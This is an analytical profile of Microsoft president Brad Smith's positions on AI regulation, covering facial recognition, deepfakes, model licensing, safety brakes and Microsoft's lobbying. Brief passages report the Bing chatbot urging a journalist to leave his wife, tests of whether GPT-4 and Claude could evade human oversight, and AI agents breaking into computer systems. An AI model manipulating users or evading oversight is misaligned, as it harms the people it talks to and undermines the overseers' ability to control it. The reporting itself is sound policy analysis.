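# Brad Smith of Microsoft and his positions on AI regulation

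## Brad Smith's role at Microsoft and his book

Brad Smith is the vice chair and president of Microsoft, which now builds AI into most of what it sells. He is a lawyer by training and runs the department that handles the company's legal work and government relations. Since 2018 he has asked legislators for rules on facial recognition, deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for a real person) and the most capable AI models. He has also argued with governments over competition, chip exports and European law.

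When Smith calls for a law, it is fair to read the call as Microsoft's because of his position as president. Under Microsoft's rules for its part in US politics, last amended in August 2025, the head of US government affairs reports directly to the president, who reports to the chief executive. A board committee oversees the work and receives formal reports twice a year. The rules also tie political spending to the company's interests and exclude "the personal agenda of individual officers". However, Smith's speeches and blog posts bind the company to very little.

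### From antitrust lawyer to president

Smith grew up in Appleton, Wisconsin, and studied at Princeton and at Columbia's law school. In 1986 the Washington law firm Covington & Burling offered him a job, and he said he would take it only if he could have a personal computer on his desk. The firm's management committee had to approve the request, he told the World Economic Forum in a 2024 interview. A few years later, when software companies needed lawyers, colleagues remembered his interest in computers, and he began working for Microsoft as an outside lawyer. He turned down the company's first offer of a permanent post because he already had its most interesting projects. By his account, Microsoft replied that it wanted him to find things it should be doing but wasn't.

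Smith joined Microsoft in 1993 and led its European legal team in Paris for three years, then spent five years as deputy general counsel, according to the World Affairs Council's short biography, *Brad Smith*. Microsoft made him general counsel, its top lawyer, in 2002.

Microsoft was then in serious antitrust trouble. The US Justice Department and a group of states had sued it in 1998 over its use of Windows to hold off rival software, and the European Commission fined it €497 million in 2004. By his own account, Smith had won his promotion with a one-slide presentation that said it was time to make peace. He spent the next decade resolving such disputes with governments and competitors, according to *Brad Smith*, a profile from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency.

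The lessons he took from those years show most clearly in how he talks about regulators. He told the World Economic Forum that a ruling from another continent can arrive at 2:30 in the morning, and that he looks for a way around or over the wall because a setback is a defeat only for those who give up. In an April 2020 podcast from Microsoft Research, the company's research arm, he predicted that technology would be more regulated by the end of the decade and said "that will be good". A company that expects regulation has both commercial and civic reasons to help write the rules, and in Smith's account the two need not conflict.

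Smith has brought several lawsuits against the US government over customers' privacy and the rights of immigrants who came to the country as children, according to a profile by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Microsoft named Smith president in September 2015 (Nusca, 2015, *Meet Microsoft's new president*) and added the title of vice chair in September 2021. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the second title as an additional executive role and said he would still report to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Nadella attributed the promotion to Smith's work "with governments and other external stakeholders around the world". *Meet Microsoft's new vice chairman* (Isidore, 2021) noted that it was unusual for a lawyer to rise so high at a company whose earlier leaders came from technology.

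Nadella runs the business and makes the final decisions on products and investments, including the partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024, heads Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models. Suleyman also writes publicly about the dangers of AI, but the staff who negotiate over legislation work for Smith. *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Smith's responsibilities grew again in September 2026, when Microsoft moved its communications staff out of marketing and put them under him.

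### The department and its means

Smith runs Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs department, or CELA. An older profile, the World Economic Forum's *Brad Smith*, lists its work as legal matters, patents and their licensing, philanthropy, government affairs, public policy and corporate governance. Few companies put all of this under one person. Smith both defends Microsoft in competition cases and decides what it asks of the legislators who write competition law.

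Smith's department has grown along with his role. The World Affairs Council gave its size as more than 1,300 staff in an early profile, and Microsoft Research gave more than 1,400 in 2020. The most recent figure, in the ITU's *Brad Smith*, is roughly 2,000 people based in 54 countries and working in more than 120. The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency, and Smith sits on a commission of its AI for Good program. Most of these profiles share whole sentences, including the New York Times's description of Smith as "a de facto ambassador for the technology industry at large", so they probably draw on text that Microsoft supplied. They are useful for dates and headcounts, but they are poor evidence of how people outside the company rate him.

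Much of the department's work is public. Smith publishes positions on a company blog, *Microsoft On the Issues*, and has testified many times before Congress and other legislatures. Less visibly, corporate lobbyists advise officials and draft legislative proposals, often through industry groups.

Microsoft spent between $9.4 million and $10.1 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, according to two tallies of its lobbying disclosures. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Bloomberg's total of $9.36 million. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, from the campaign group Issue One, gives $10.1 million, 2% less than in 2024.

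The quarterly figures fit the lower total:

- Quiver Quantitative, a data site that republishes the filings, shows $2.35 million for the first quarter.
- A second notice from Quiver Quantitative shows $2.57 million for the second.
- Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts the third at $2 million.
- Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) puts the fourth at $2.4 million.

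Bloomberg and Issue One both give $26.29 million for Meta but differ again on Alphabet, Google's parent. Issue One may include filings by subsidiaries, but that is a guess. By either count, Microsoft spent less than half as much as Meta. Its spending has since risen to about $3 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

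In July 2025, Microsoft reported in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) that it had lobbied on facial recognition, the TAKE IT DOWN Act (a bill on intimate images shared without consent), and the authorization and funding of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI. A year later, in the *Lobbying Report* (2026), the company no longer listed the institute but did list "AI Legislation", AI fraud, digital replicas of real people and the Defense Department's adoption of AI. It named thirteen lobbyists under the heading that covers most of the AI topics, and Smith was not one of them.

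These lobbying filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so they don't show whether Microsoft's lobbyists privately sought the policies Smith called for in public. The dollar totals are also a poor measure of his influence, because US law does not count public speeches or congressional testimony as lobbying contacts.

Microsoft says on its *Public policy engagement* page that it does not donate to candidates or pay for election advertising, but that a committee funded by employees and shareholders does give to candidates. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Microsoft joined Alphabet, Apple and Meta in pledging money for President Trump's White House ballroom. CELA also pays Microsoft's dues to trade associations. Under Microsoft's rules, membership does not imply agreement with everything a group advocates, and the company will not support groups that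 work mainly against its direct business interests. An association partly funded by Microsoft could therefore oppose a bill that Smith has praised.

### *Tools and Weapons*

Smith set out the reasoning behind his positions in *Tools and Weapons: The Promise and the Peril of the Digital Age* (2019), which he wrote with Carol Ann Browne, then Microsoft's senior director of external relations and executive communications. The title reflects the book's first premise, that any technology can both help and harm, and can do more of each as it becomes more powerful. Smith told the World Economic Forum, "The more powerful the tool, the more formidable the weapon." He and Browne conclude from this that the companies that build digital technology must take more responsibility for its effects, and that governments must move faster to regulate it.

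The chapter on AI and ethics is about what computers should do, as distinct from what they can do. It is built around six principles that Microsoft published in 2018. As Smith explained to Microsoft Research, four of them concern how a system behaves: it should be fair, protect privacy and security, be safe and reliable, and serve everyone, including people with disabilities. These four depend on the fifth, transparency, because people cannot trust what they cannot check. The sixth, accountability, underlies all the others, and by it Smith means both that machines must be accountable to people and that the people who make them must be accountable to society.

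After listing the principles, Smith grants that stating them does not put them into practice. A company has to turn them into policies and development standards, train its staff, and measure compliance, all worldwide. Even if Microsoft did this, another developer could still build something harmful. Smith concludes that the only way to hold everyone to ethical standards is to "enact them into law". The argument is a good one, because voluntary promises do not restrain developers who are unwilling to make them, and it goes against his own industry's preference for self-regulation.

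His historical argument is weaker. Smith told Microsoft Research that digital technology had probably gone unregulated for longer than any other important technology since the 1850s, and he compared it with food, drugs, cars and aircraft. He was still making this kind of argument in October 2026, when he told the BBC that milk is more regulated than AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. The argument is persuasive when applied to product safety standards, but as a claim about regulation in general it is hard to reconcile with European privacy law or with the decade he spent on antitrust cases.

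The chapter on work in *Tools and Weapons* opens in Brooklyn in December 1922, when the New York fire department retired its last horse-drawn engine, and traces the effects from the horses to the farmers who had grown their feed. The example is meant to show that a new technology changes jobs far from where it is first installed, and that early forecasts tend to miss this. In 2024, Smith recommended to the World Economic Forum a history of the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machines, and called it a cautionary tale. He mostly proposes training and wider access to technology, and says less about who should bear the losses in the meantime.

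The chapter on China describes American and Chinese technology markets as growing apart and treats a complete split as costly for both. Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, so the authors are hardly neutral on the subject. In 2020 Smith named Brussels and Beijing as the two capitals where regulation moves fastest. Another chapter covers facial recognition, the first issue to test whether his call for regulation could produce a law.

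Smith and his co-author are both Microsoft executives, so they have an interest in how technology is regulated. Smith wants what he calls a "regulatory floor", a minimum standard for everyone. A company with a legal department of Microsoft's size can meet such a standard more cheaply than a start-up can, and Microsoft benefits further if it already meets the standard. This doesn't make the argument for a floor wrong, but it makes the details of the standard matter more than the call for one. The book's thesis is vague about those details, because "do more" and "move faster" could describe a strict law or a weak one.

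Smith later told the World Economic Forum that regulators should copy software developers by starting with something narrow, releasing it quickly, learning from it and building on it. Where even a narrow law would take too long, he favors agreements among companies, governments and civil society. He cited the Christchurch Call of 2019, which followed the mosque shootings in New Zealand and changed how technology companies work together to stop videos of mass shootings from spreading.

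### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

In February 2020, Smith signed a voluntary agreement on AI, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies medical and bioethical questions, sponsored it. The first signatories were the academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and the network equipment maker Cisco and representatives of several Asian religions signed in 2024.

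The list is almost the same as Microsoft's own six principles, with "impartiality" for fairness and "responsibility" for accountability. Microsoft therefore promised in Rome roughly what it had already promised in 2018. The signatories said they wanted to work together and encourage new forms of regulation, and gave facial recognition as an example of a technology that needs them. They set up no inspections or penalties, so a company that ignored the text would have suffered only some damage to its reputation.

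The Call may still have done some good, since it brought religious leaders and engineers into the same discussion and gave later signatories a text to sign. But it fails the test Smith described in a podcast Microsoft Research published about a month later, because a developer who does not care about the principles can decline to sign.

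## Laws on facial recognition and deepfakes

Smith had been asking for a law on facial recognition for more than a year and a half when the Rome Call for AI Ethics named it as a technology that needed new rules. In 2024 he made similar requests about deepfakes. Legislators have since acted on both, and each time he got part of what he wanted.

### Facial recognition

Microsoft came under pressure over facial recognition twice in 2018, first from researchers and then from its own staff. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photo whether someone is a man or a woman. The usual test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist determined the skin type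 of each face. Microsoft's software had the lowest overall error rate of the three, 6.3%, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Differences in photo quality do not seem to explain the result. The European portraits were generally sharper, but in the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, *Gender Shades* found that all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. The test did not measure how well software matches a face to a name, which is what police mostly want it to do, though later US government tests found uneven error rates in some of those systems too. Microsoft released a new version in June 2018, and by August the gap between its best and worst groups was down to about 1.5 percentage points. Outside testing had led to quick improvement, and Smith soon asked for a law that would make more of it possible.

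The staff protest concerned Microsoft's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January 2018 Microsoft had published a marketing post about the contract that mentioned how the agency might use facial recognition. The post spread online in June, while the government was separating immigrant children from their parents at the southern border, and more than 100 employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. Smith did not offer to cancel it, but replied in July, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), that ICE was using the contract for email, calendars and documents and not for facial recognition.

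Smith argued that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. He added that if one company refused to sell facial recognition to governments, they could buy it from another. At this stage he mostly raised questions for legislators, and he wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission to answer them.

By December 2018 Smith had specific proposals. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he asked for laws that would do the following:

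- make vendors explain the limits of their technology and let independent testers check it for accuracy and bias
- make users of the technology have a person review any result before a decision with serious consequences
- make shops and websites post a clear notice when they identify customers by face
- stop police from tracking a particular person in public without a court order, except in an emergency

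The third proposal was weak because it would treat anyone who walked past the notice into the shop as having consented. Smith acknowledged that consumer groups wanted more and that European law already required more, but he preferred to take one quick step and learn from it.

The same post set out six principles for Microsoft's own work: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Several commit the company only to "encourage" its customers or to "strive" for something. Microsoft made firmer commitments in two of them. It said that its terms of service would forbid unlawful discrimination, and that it would not deploy facial recognition in police surveillance that, in its own judgment, would put democratic freedoms at risk.

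At a Stanford conference in April 2019, Smith said Microsoft had refused to put facial recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California police agency, which wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped (Claims Journal, 2019). He expected the software to lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities more often, because it had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. He said Microsoft had also refused to put the technology in cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated "not free". It did sell the technology to an American prison. Microsoft would not name the customers it had refused, so Smith's account is the only evidence outsiders have of these refusals.

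#### Washington State's law

Smith's proposals got their first real test in Washington, Microsoft's home state. Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* reported that Microsoft lobbied in 2019 against a bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The bill would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until they met certain conditions, including a report from the state attorney general showing equal accuracy across skin colors, genders and ages.

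Microsoft helped draft a rival bill, which passed the state Senate. The House then added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft opposed that version and the bill failed, according to *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a Wired article reprinted by MacSurfer. Perhaps no vendor could have certified perfectly equal performance in 2019. Still, the episode shows that Microsoft would accept outside testing as a legal minimum, but not a rule that kept a product off the market until it passed testing.

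The bill that succeeded in March 2020, SB 6280, covers only state and local agencies. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) describes what they must do:

1. The agency files a notice with its city council or other supervising body, saying what it wants the technology for.
2. It publishes an accountability report on the planned use, the rate of false matches and data security. The public can comment, and the agency updates the report every two years.
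3. It requires the vendor to give independent testers access. If they find a material, unfair difference between groups, the vendor has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it.
4. It trains its staff. If it will use the technology for decisions on matters such as housing, jobs or health care, it first tests the system under working conditions and then has a person review those decisions.
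5. It gets a warrant before it tracks someone persistently or identifies people in real time. There are exceptions for emergencies and, with a court order, for finding missing people or identifying the dead.
6. Police may not treat a match as their only grounds for probable cause, and prosecutors' side of the case must include timely notice to defendants that an agency used the technology on them.

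Washington's legislators work part-time, and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was also a program manager at Microsoft, which was a conflict of interest. A Microsoft policy director testified for the bill in front of him, and its terms mostly matched what Smith had proposed in 2018. Nguyen said that his concern about misuse did not come from Microsoft and that he was putting more oversight on the industry. The bill also needed many votes besides his, and the final votes were close, at 27 to 21 in the Senate and 53 to 43 in the House.

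The ACLU of Washington opposed SB 6280 because it wanted a moratorium, so that the communities most affected could decide whether agencies should use facial recognition at all. It also objected that agencies could use face scans to help decide who got housing, food or health care. The law required human review of these decisions but defined it loosely, and the ACLU argued that people tend to defer to a computer's answer. It warned that police could scan whole crowds without restriction if they did not do it in real time. That warning is slightly overstated, since the law forbids agencies to record how people exercise their right to free speech.

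The ACLU had a stronger case on enforcement. No regulator has to approve the accountability reports, and the ACLU could find no penalty for an agency that ignored the law. Biometric Update noted that the law gives individuals no right to sue, and that the state's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed it, for roughly the opposite reasons to the ACLU's. Governor Jay Inslee vetoed a task force, the only part of the law that gave community representatives a formal role.

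Smith defended Washington State's facial recognition law in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. He wrote that arguments over whether to ban the technology had ended in gridlock, while Washington had found a way to control it and still use it to find missing people. He was right about the gridlock, but Microsoft had contributed to it by opposing both the ACLU's proposed moratorium and the stricter House bill.

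#### The halt on police sales

Less than three months later, on June 11, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". IBM and Amazon had already announced limits that week (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Smith said Microsoft was not selling to US police at the time, so the promise could cost it only future sales. It also meant Microsoft would not sell to police in Washington State, even though Smith had praised the state's new law.

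Microsoft kept the halt in the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business customers, which forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. The code also bars police anywhere from running real-time face searches from body or dashboard cameras. Smith said he had refused to sell the technology for a similar use in California. The first rule does not mention federal agencies such as ICE, although the second would cover their agents on patrol. Both rules apply to Microsoft's own AI services. Smith had conceded in 2018 that customers who built their own facial recognition on Microsoft's general cloud infrastructure were harder to control.

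Congress has not passed the national law Smith was waiting for. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). Meanwhile police are getting the technology elsewhere. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Homeland Security plan to give local officers the app that immigration agents use. Smith described this problem in 2018, when he said one company's refusal would not be enough.

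### Deepfakes

Smith started with a voluntary agreement on deepfakes and asked for laws a few months later. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, TikTok and X.

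The accord covers audio, video and images that fake a candidate or election official, or that mislead people about when, where or how to vote. The signatories promised to work on ways of marking and detecting such material, to check their own models for the risk, and to tell the public what they were doing. They also promised to respond appropriately to deceptive fakes they found, but not to remove every one. The accord has no penalties, and each company decides which of its promises apply to its products.

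Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct is stricter. It forbids business customers to simulate a politician's voice or image, even with their consent, or to look for provenance marks (data showing where a file came from) to remove them. Customers who break these rules can lose access to the service, but enforcement is up to Microsoft.

Deepfakes seem to have mattered less in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of their cases. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Neither study shows that the accord helped, because nobody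 knows how many fakes there would have been without it. Both also relied on publicly known cases, so they could have missed fakes shared in private messages.

Smith turned to legislation in July 2024 with a white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, which made three main requests of US lawmakers.

The first was a "deepfake fraud statute", a law specifically against using AI fakes to steal. Congress does not appear to have passed one, and Microsoft was still lobbying on AI fraud in 2026. Existing federal fraud law already applies to a thief who uses a cloned voice, so a new statute would mainly make such cases easier to prosecute.

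The second request was for Congress to require AI providers to label synthetic content with provenance tools. California acted first, passing a law in September 2024 that requires large generative AI providers to embed provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems produce. It later moved the start date to August 2026. The EU's AI Act also requires labeling. These labels help honest users more than they hinder dishonest ones, who can remove them or use a model that never adds them.

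Smith got the most on his third request, to update the laws on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent so that they clearly cover AI-made content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such intimate images, real or AI-made, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the removal rule has too few safeguards against false complaints and that platforms short of time will delete lawful material without checking.

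Smith can claim only limited credit for the act. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024, a month before the white paper, and teenage victims campaigned for it. Federal law on child sexual abuse material also needed less updating than the law on adult images, because it already covered computer-generated pictures that look like a real child.

The European Union has gone further by banning tools that make fake nude pictures of real people, known as "nudification" apps. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, applies only once someone publishes an image or threatens to, and by then the victim may already have been harmed.

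## Licences, safety brakes and government testing of AI models

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Smith asked the government to license the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them. This was much broader than his proposals on facial recognition and deepfakes, which dealt with particular uses of AI. Congress has not created these licenses. By 2026 the US government was holding back some models even without a licensing system, and Smith was again asking for part of his 2023 plan.

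### The Blueprint

Smith made his case in *Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft white paper that he called a blueprint. He wanted governments to do five things:

- build on existing safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency
- require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure
- give different legal duties to the companies at each layer of the technology
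- make AI more transparent and open it to academics and nonprofits
- work with companies on the social problems that AI causes

Smith's layers were applications such as ChatGPT, the models underneath them such as GPT-4, and the data centers where companies train and run the models. He expected applications to affect people's safety and rights the most, but he asked for the least new law there. A bank may not reject mortgage applicants because of their race, with or without AI, so he thought regulators mainly needed the expertise to enforce existing rules.

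Smith wanted new laws for "highly capable" models and a new agency to administer them. To get a licence, a developer might have to notify the agency before starting a large training run, check the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The developer would then limit the release according to the risk and monitor the model afterwards.

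Smith wanted these rules to apply to only a few frontier models. He suggested picking them at first by the computing power used in training, and later by what they can do, since better training methods would soon make computing power a poor guide. The later test can make advance notice impossible, a drawback he did not discuss. Developers know before training starts how much computing power they will use, but they often find out what a model can do only afterwards.

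The data centers would need licenses too, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps export controls. Smith borrowed another condition from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. A cloud provider would have to know who was using a powerful model for sensitive purposes, and might have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centers. Smith left open who should collect and keep the customer data, an important question for privacy.

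President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put a small part of this into effect by requiring developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A safety brake on the electricity grid

Smith took the idea of a safety brake from elevators. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his elevator in front of a crowd in New York, and the brake caught the car. Smith's plan for AI would apply, for example, to a system that a power company uses to decide which plants run and where the current goes.

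1. The government decides whether the system needs a brake. This one would, because it acts on a large network, directs physical equipment, works at least partly on its own, and could do widespread harm. An AI assistant that drafts the same company's emails would not.
2. The developer builds in a way to detect unintended behavior and disengage the system.
3. The power company tests the system regularly and has to show that people can stay in control of it.
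4. The company runs the system only in a licensed data center, whose operator has a separate way to step in if the built-in brake fails.

A stopped elevator is safe, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so something must take over as soon as the AI is off. Smith does not explain what that would be. Simpler software or human operators could do it, although operators who rarely run the grid by hand may be out of practice.

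Smith considered whether an AI system could work around its safety brake. He answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight. This was a fair answer in 2023, but it applied only to the models of the time, and Smith himself said such testing had to continue.

### The Senate hearing

In September 2023 Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The two senators had just published a framework for an AI law that included licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, and liability for companies whose AI causes harm. Blumenthal also wanted individuals to be able to sue.

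In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Smith endorsed the licenses, the oversight body and safety brakes. He also thought Congress should replace Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI. This was a real concession, since Microsoft runs a chatbot. But he did not mention private lawsuits, which do not depend on a regulator's willingness to act.

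Hawley challenged Smith the most, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Microsoft let children use its Bing chatbot from the age of 13, and Hawley asked Smith to raise the limit and verify ages properly. He reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day, and that he did not want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra. Hawley said he did not want children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig".

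Smith then said he was not asking for trust. "That's why you have a licensing obligation," he said. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Children could already use the product, but Smith was reassuring their parents with a law that Congress had not passed. He did not promise to raise the minimum age.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that transparency, ethical principles and work on bias were all "half measures". He thought them necessary, but said that companies turn them into box-checking and keep the business models that cause the harm. He wanted liability for badly designed systems, duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data companies use, and bans on some uses, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public.

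Smith said Hartzog was right about half measures. But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked what the term meant, he said only that they would have to define it and that everyone could agree half measures were not good enough. His licensing plan goes beyond a half measure in one respect, because the government could keep a model off the market. But most of the conditions for a license are assessments and tests of the kind Hartzog distrusted. In 2019 and 2020, Smith had also argued against a moratorium on facial recognition.

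### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 Microsoft and six other companies agreed with the White House to test their models for safety risks before release, share information about threats, protect their systems from attack, and mark AI-made audio and images. Microsoft added that it would follow NIST's risk framework and attest to its customers that it did. In the Blueprint it had already promised to have experts independent of the product team test high-risk systems, and to publish a yearly report on its AI safety work.

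Microsoft's latest transparency report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), describes joint work with government testing institutes, among other things. The company also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) for finding and reducing model abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Outsiders can check the company against these documents, but Microsoft writes them and decides which risks they cover.

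Also in July 2023, Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published guidance on testing and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. Microsoft still listed the forum among its partners in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. The forum is useful for spreading good practice, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

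### Who would gain from licenses

Licences could protect the companies that are already ahead. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023, more than many start-ups employ in total. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators at the same hearing that AI should not end up "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because it sells more chips when more companies build AI. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in June 2023 that licensing would be hard to enforce as training became cheaper. They also warned that if fewer companies built models, more products would share the same weaknesses.

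Smith replied that most developers would never need a license. He also wrote that a licensed data center would not have to belong to a company as large as Microsoft, since a power company or an AI developer could build and license its own. This is a good answer for small developers who intend to stay small, but it does little for a start-up that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because the start-up would need a license just as it became a serious competitor.

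The plan is harder to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download. Their developers cannot know which data centers run them, and cannot monitor or recall them. Under a strict "know the cloud" rule, the most capable open models would probably be illegal. One safety argument for banning them is that a dangerous model could not be recalled. Smith did not make this argument in the Blueprint, and in his testimony he listed the effect on open-source models among the details that needed more thought.

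Microsoft would also have sold access to the licensed data centers that the law required developers to use. OpenAI built GPT-4 in a Microsoft data center in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and Microsoft rents similar capacity to other companies. Developers who could not afford their own licensed data center would have had to rent from Microsoft or one of its few large rivals. Data centers are still a sensible place to regulate, since they are large, expensive and hard to hide, and the license would have exposed Microsoft itself to inspections and legal risk. Even so, a legislator would have had good reason to get the technical conditions from someone other than Microsoft.

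### The moratorium on state laws

Microsoft's lobbying in 2025 seems to have differed from Smith's positions on regulation. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to support a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The House had put the moratorium in a large tax and spending bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

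Someone can want a federal license and no state laws, and companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. But the moratorium did not come with a federal licensing law, so for up to ten years there might have been neither a federal license nor state laws. It could also have blocked a September 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. A year later, Smith himself was calling for mandatory incident reports. In 2020, he had also praised Washington State for acting on facial recognition when Congress had not.

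The evidence that Microsoft supported the moratorium comes from press reports, not from its lobbying filings. If those reports are accurate, the company worked against the only American legislatures that were passing the kind of law Smith said was necessary.

### Catastrophic risk

Smith has never argued for regulation on the grounds that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month Smith said AI was not an existential risk.

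That November, after OpenAI's board had fired and then rehired Altman, reporters in Britain asked Smith about rumors of a dangerous breakthrough at the company. He said there was no chance of AI more powerful than people within twelve months and that it would take "years, if not many decades". He added that the time to work on safety was now. He was right about the twelve months, but the rest of his forecast was too vague to test.

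In October 2026 Smith told the BBC that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety", as Constantin reported. His urgency had changed more than his outlook. He was talking about AI agents that break into computer systems, not the end of humanity, and he wanted much the same remedies as in 2023. But the warning undercuts the relaxed tone of his earlier remarks, because safety rules take years to write and nobody had since written them into federal law.

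### What Smith asked for in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models. Both restrictions had eased by the time Smith spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*.

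Smith told Nolan that the government had been right to act on an urgent risk, but that its only tool for doing so was made for exports. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules". An executive order that June had set up a voluntary review of new models before release and expressly avoided licensing. Officials had not published their criteria for choosing which models to review or which "trusted partners" could have early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone through two different processes within weeks.

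His criticism was fair, and it also served Microsoft's interests. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and its customers will not build on a model that could suddenly become unavailable. But he did not say the restrictions were too harsh. A licensing agency like the one he proposed in 2023 could have kept the same models off the market for longer, though it would have had to explain why.

Smith made three specific proposals in October. By then, safety incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic had increased the pressure for regulation, and he said in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

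Smith wanted an emergency brake on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the company that runs the model and in the cloud that hosts it. This extended his 2023 safety brake to autonomous devices, though he had already mentioned self-driving cars to the Senate. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called for an emergency brake. As Smith described it, though, the brake might not cover an agent that controls no equipment but breaks into computers over the internet.

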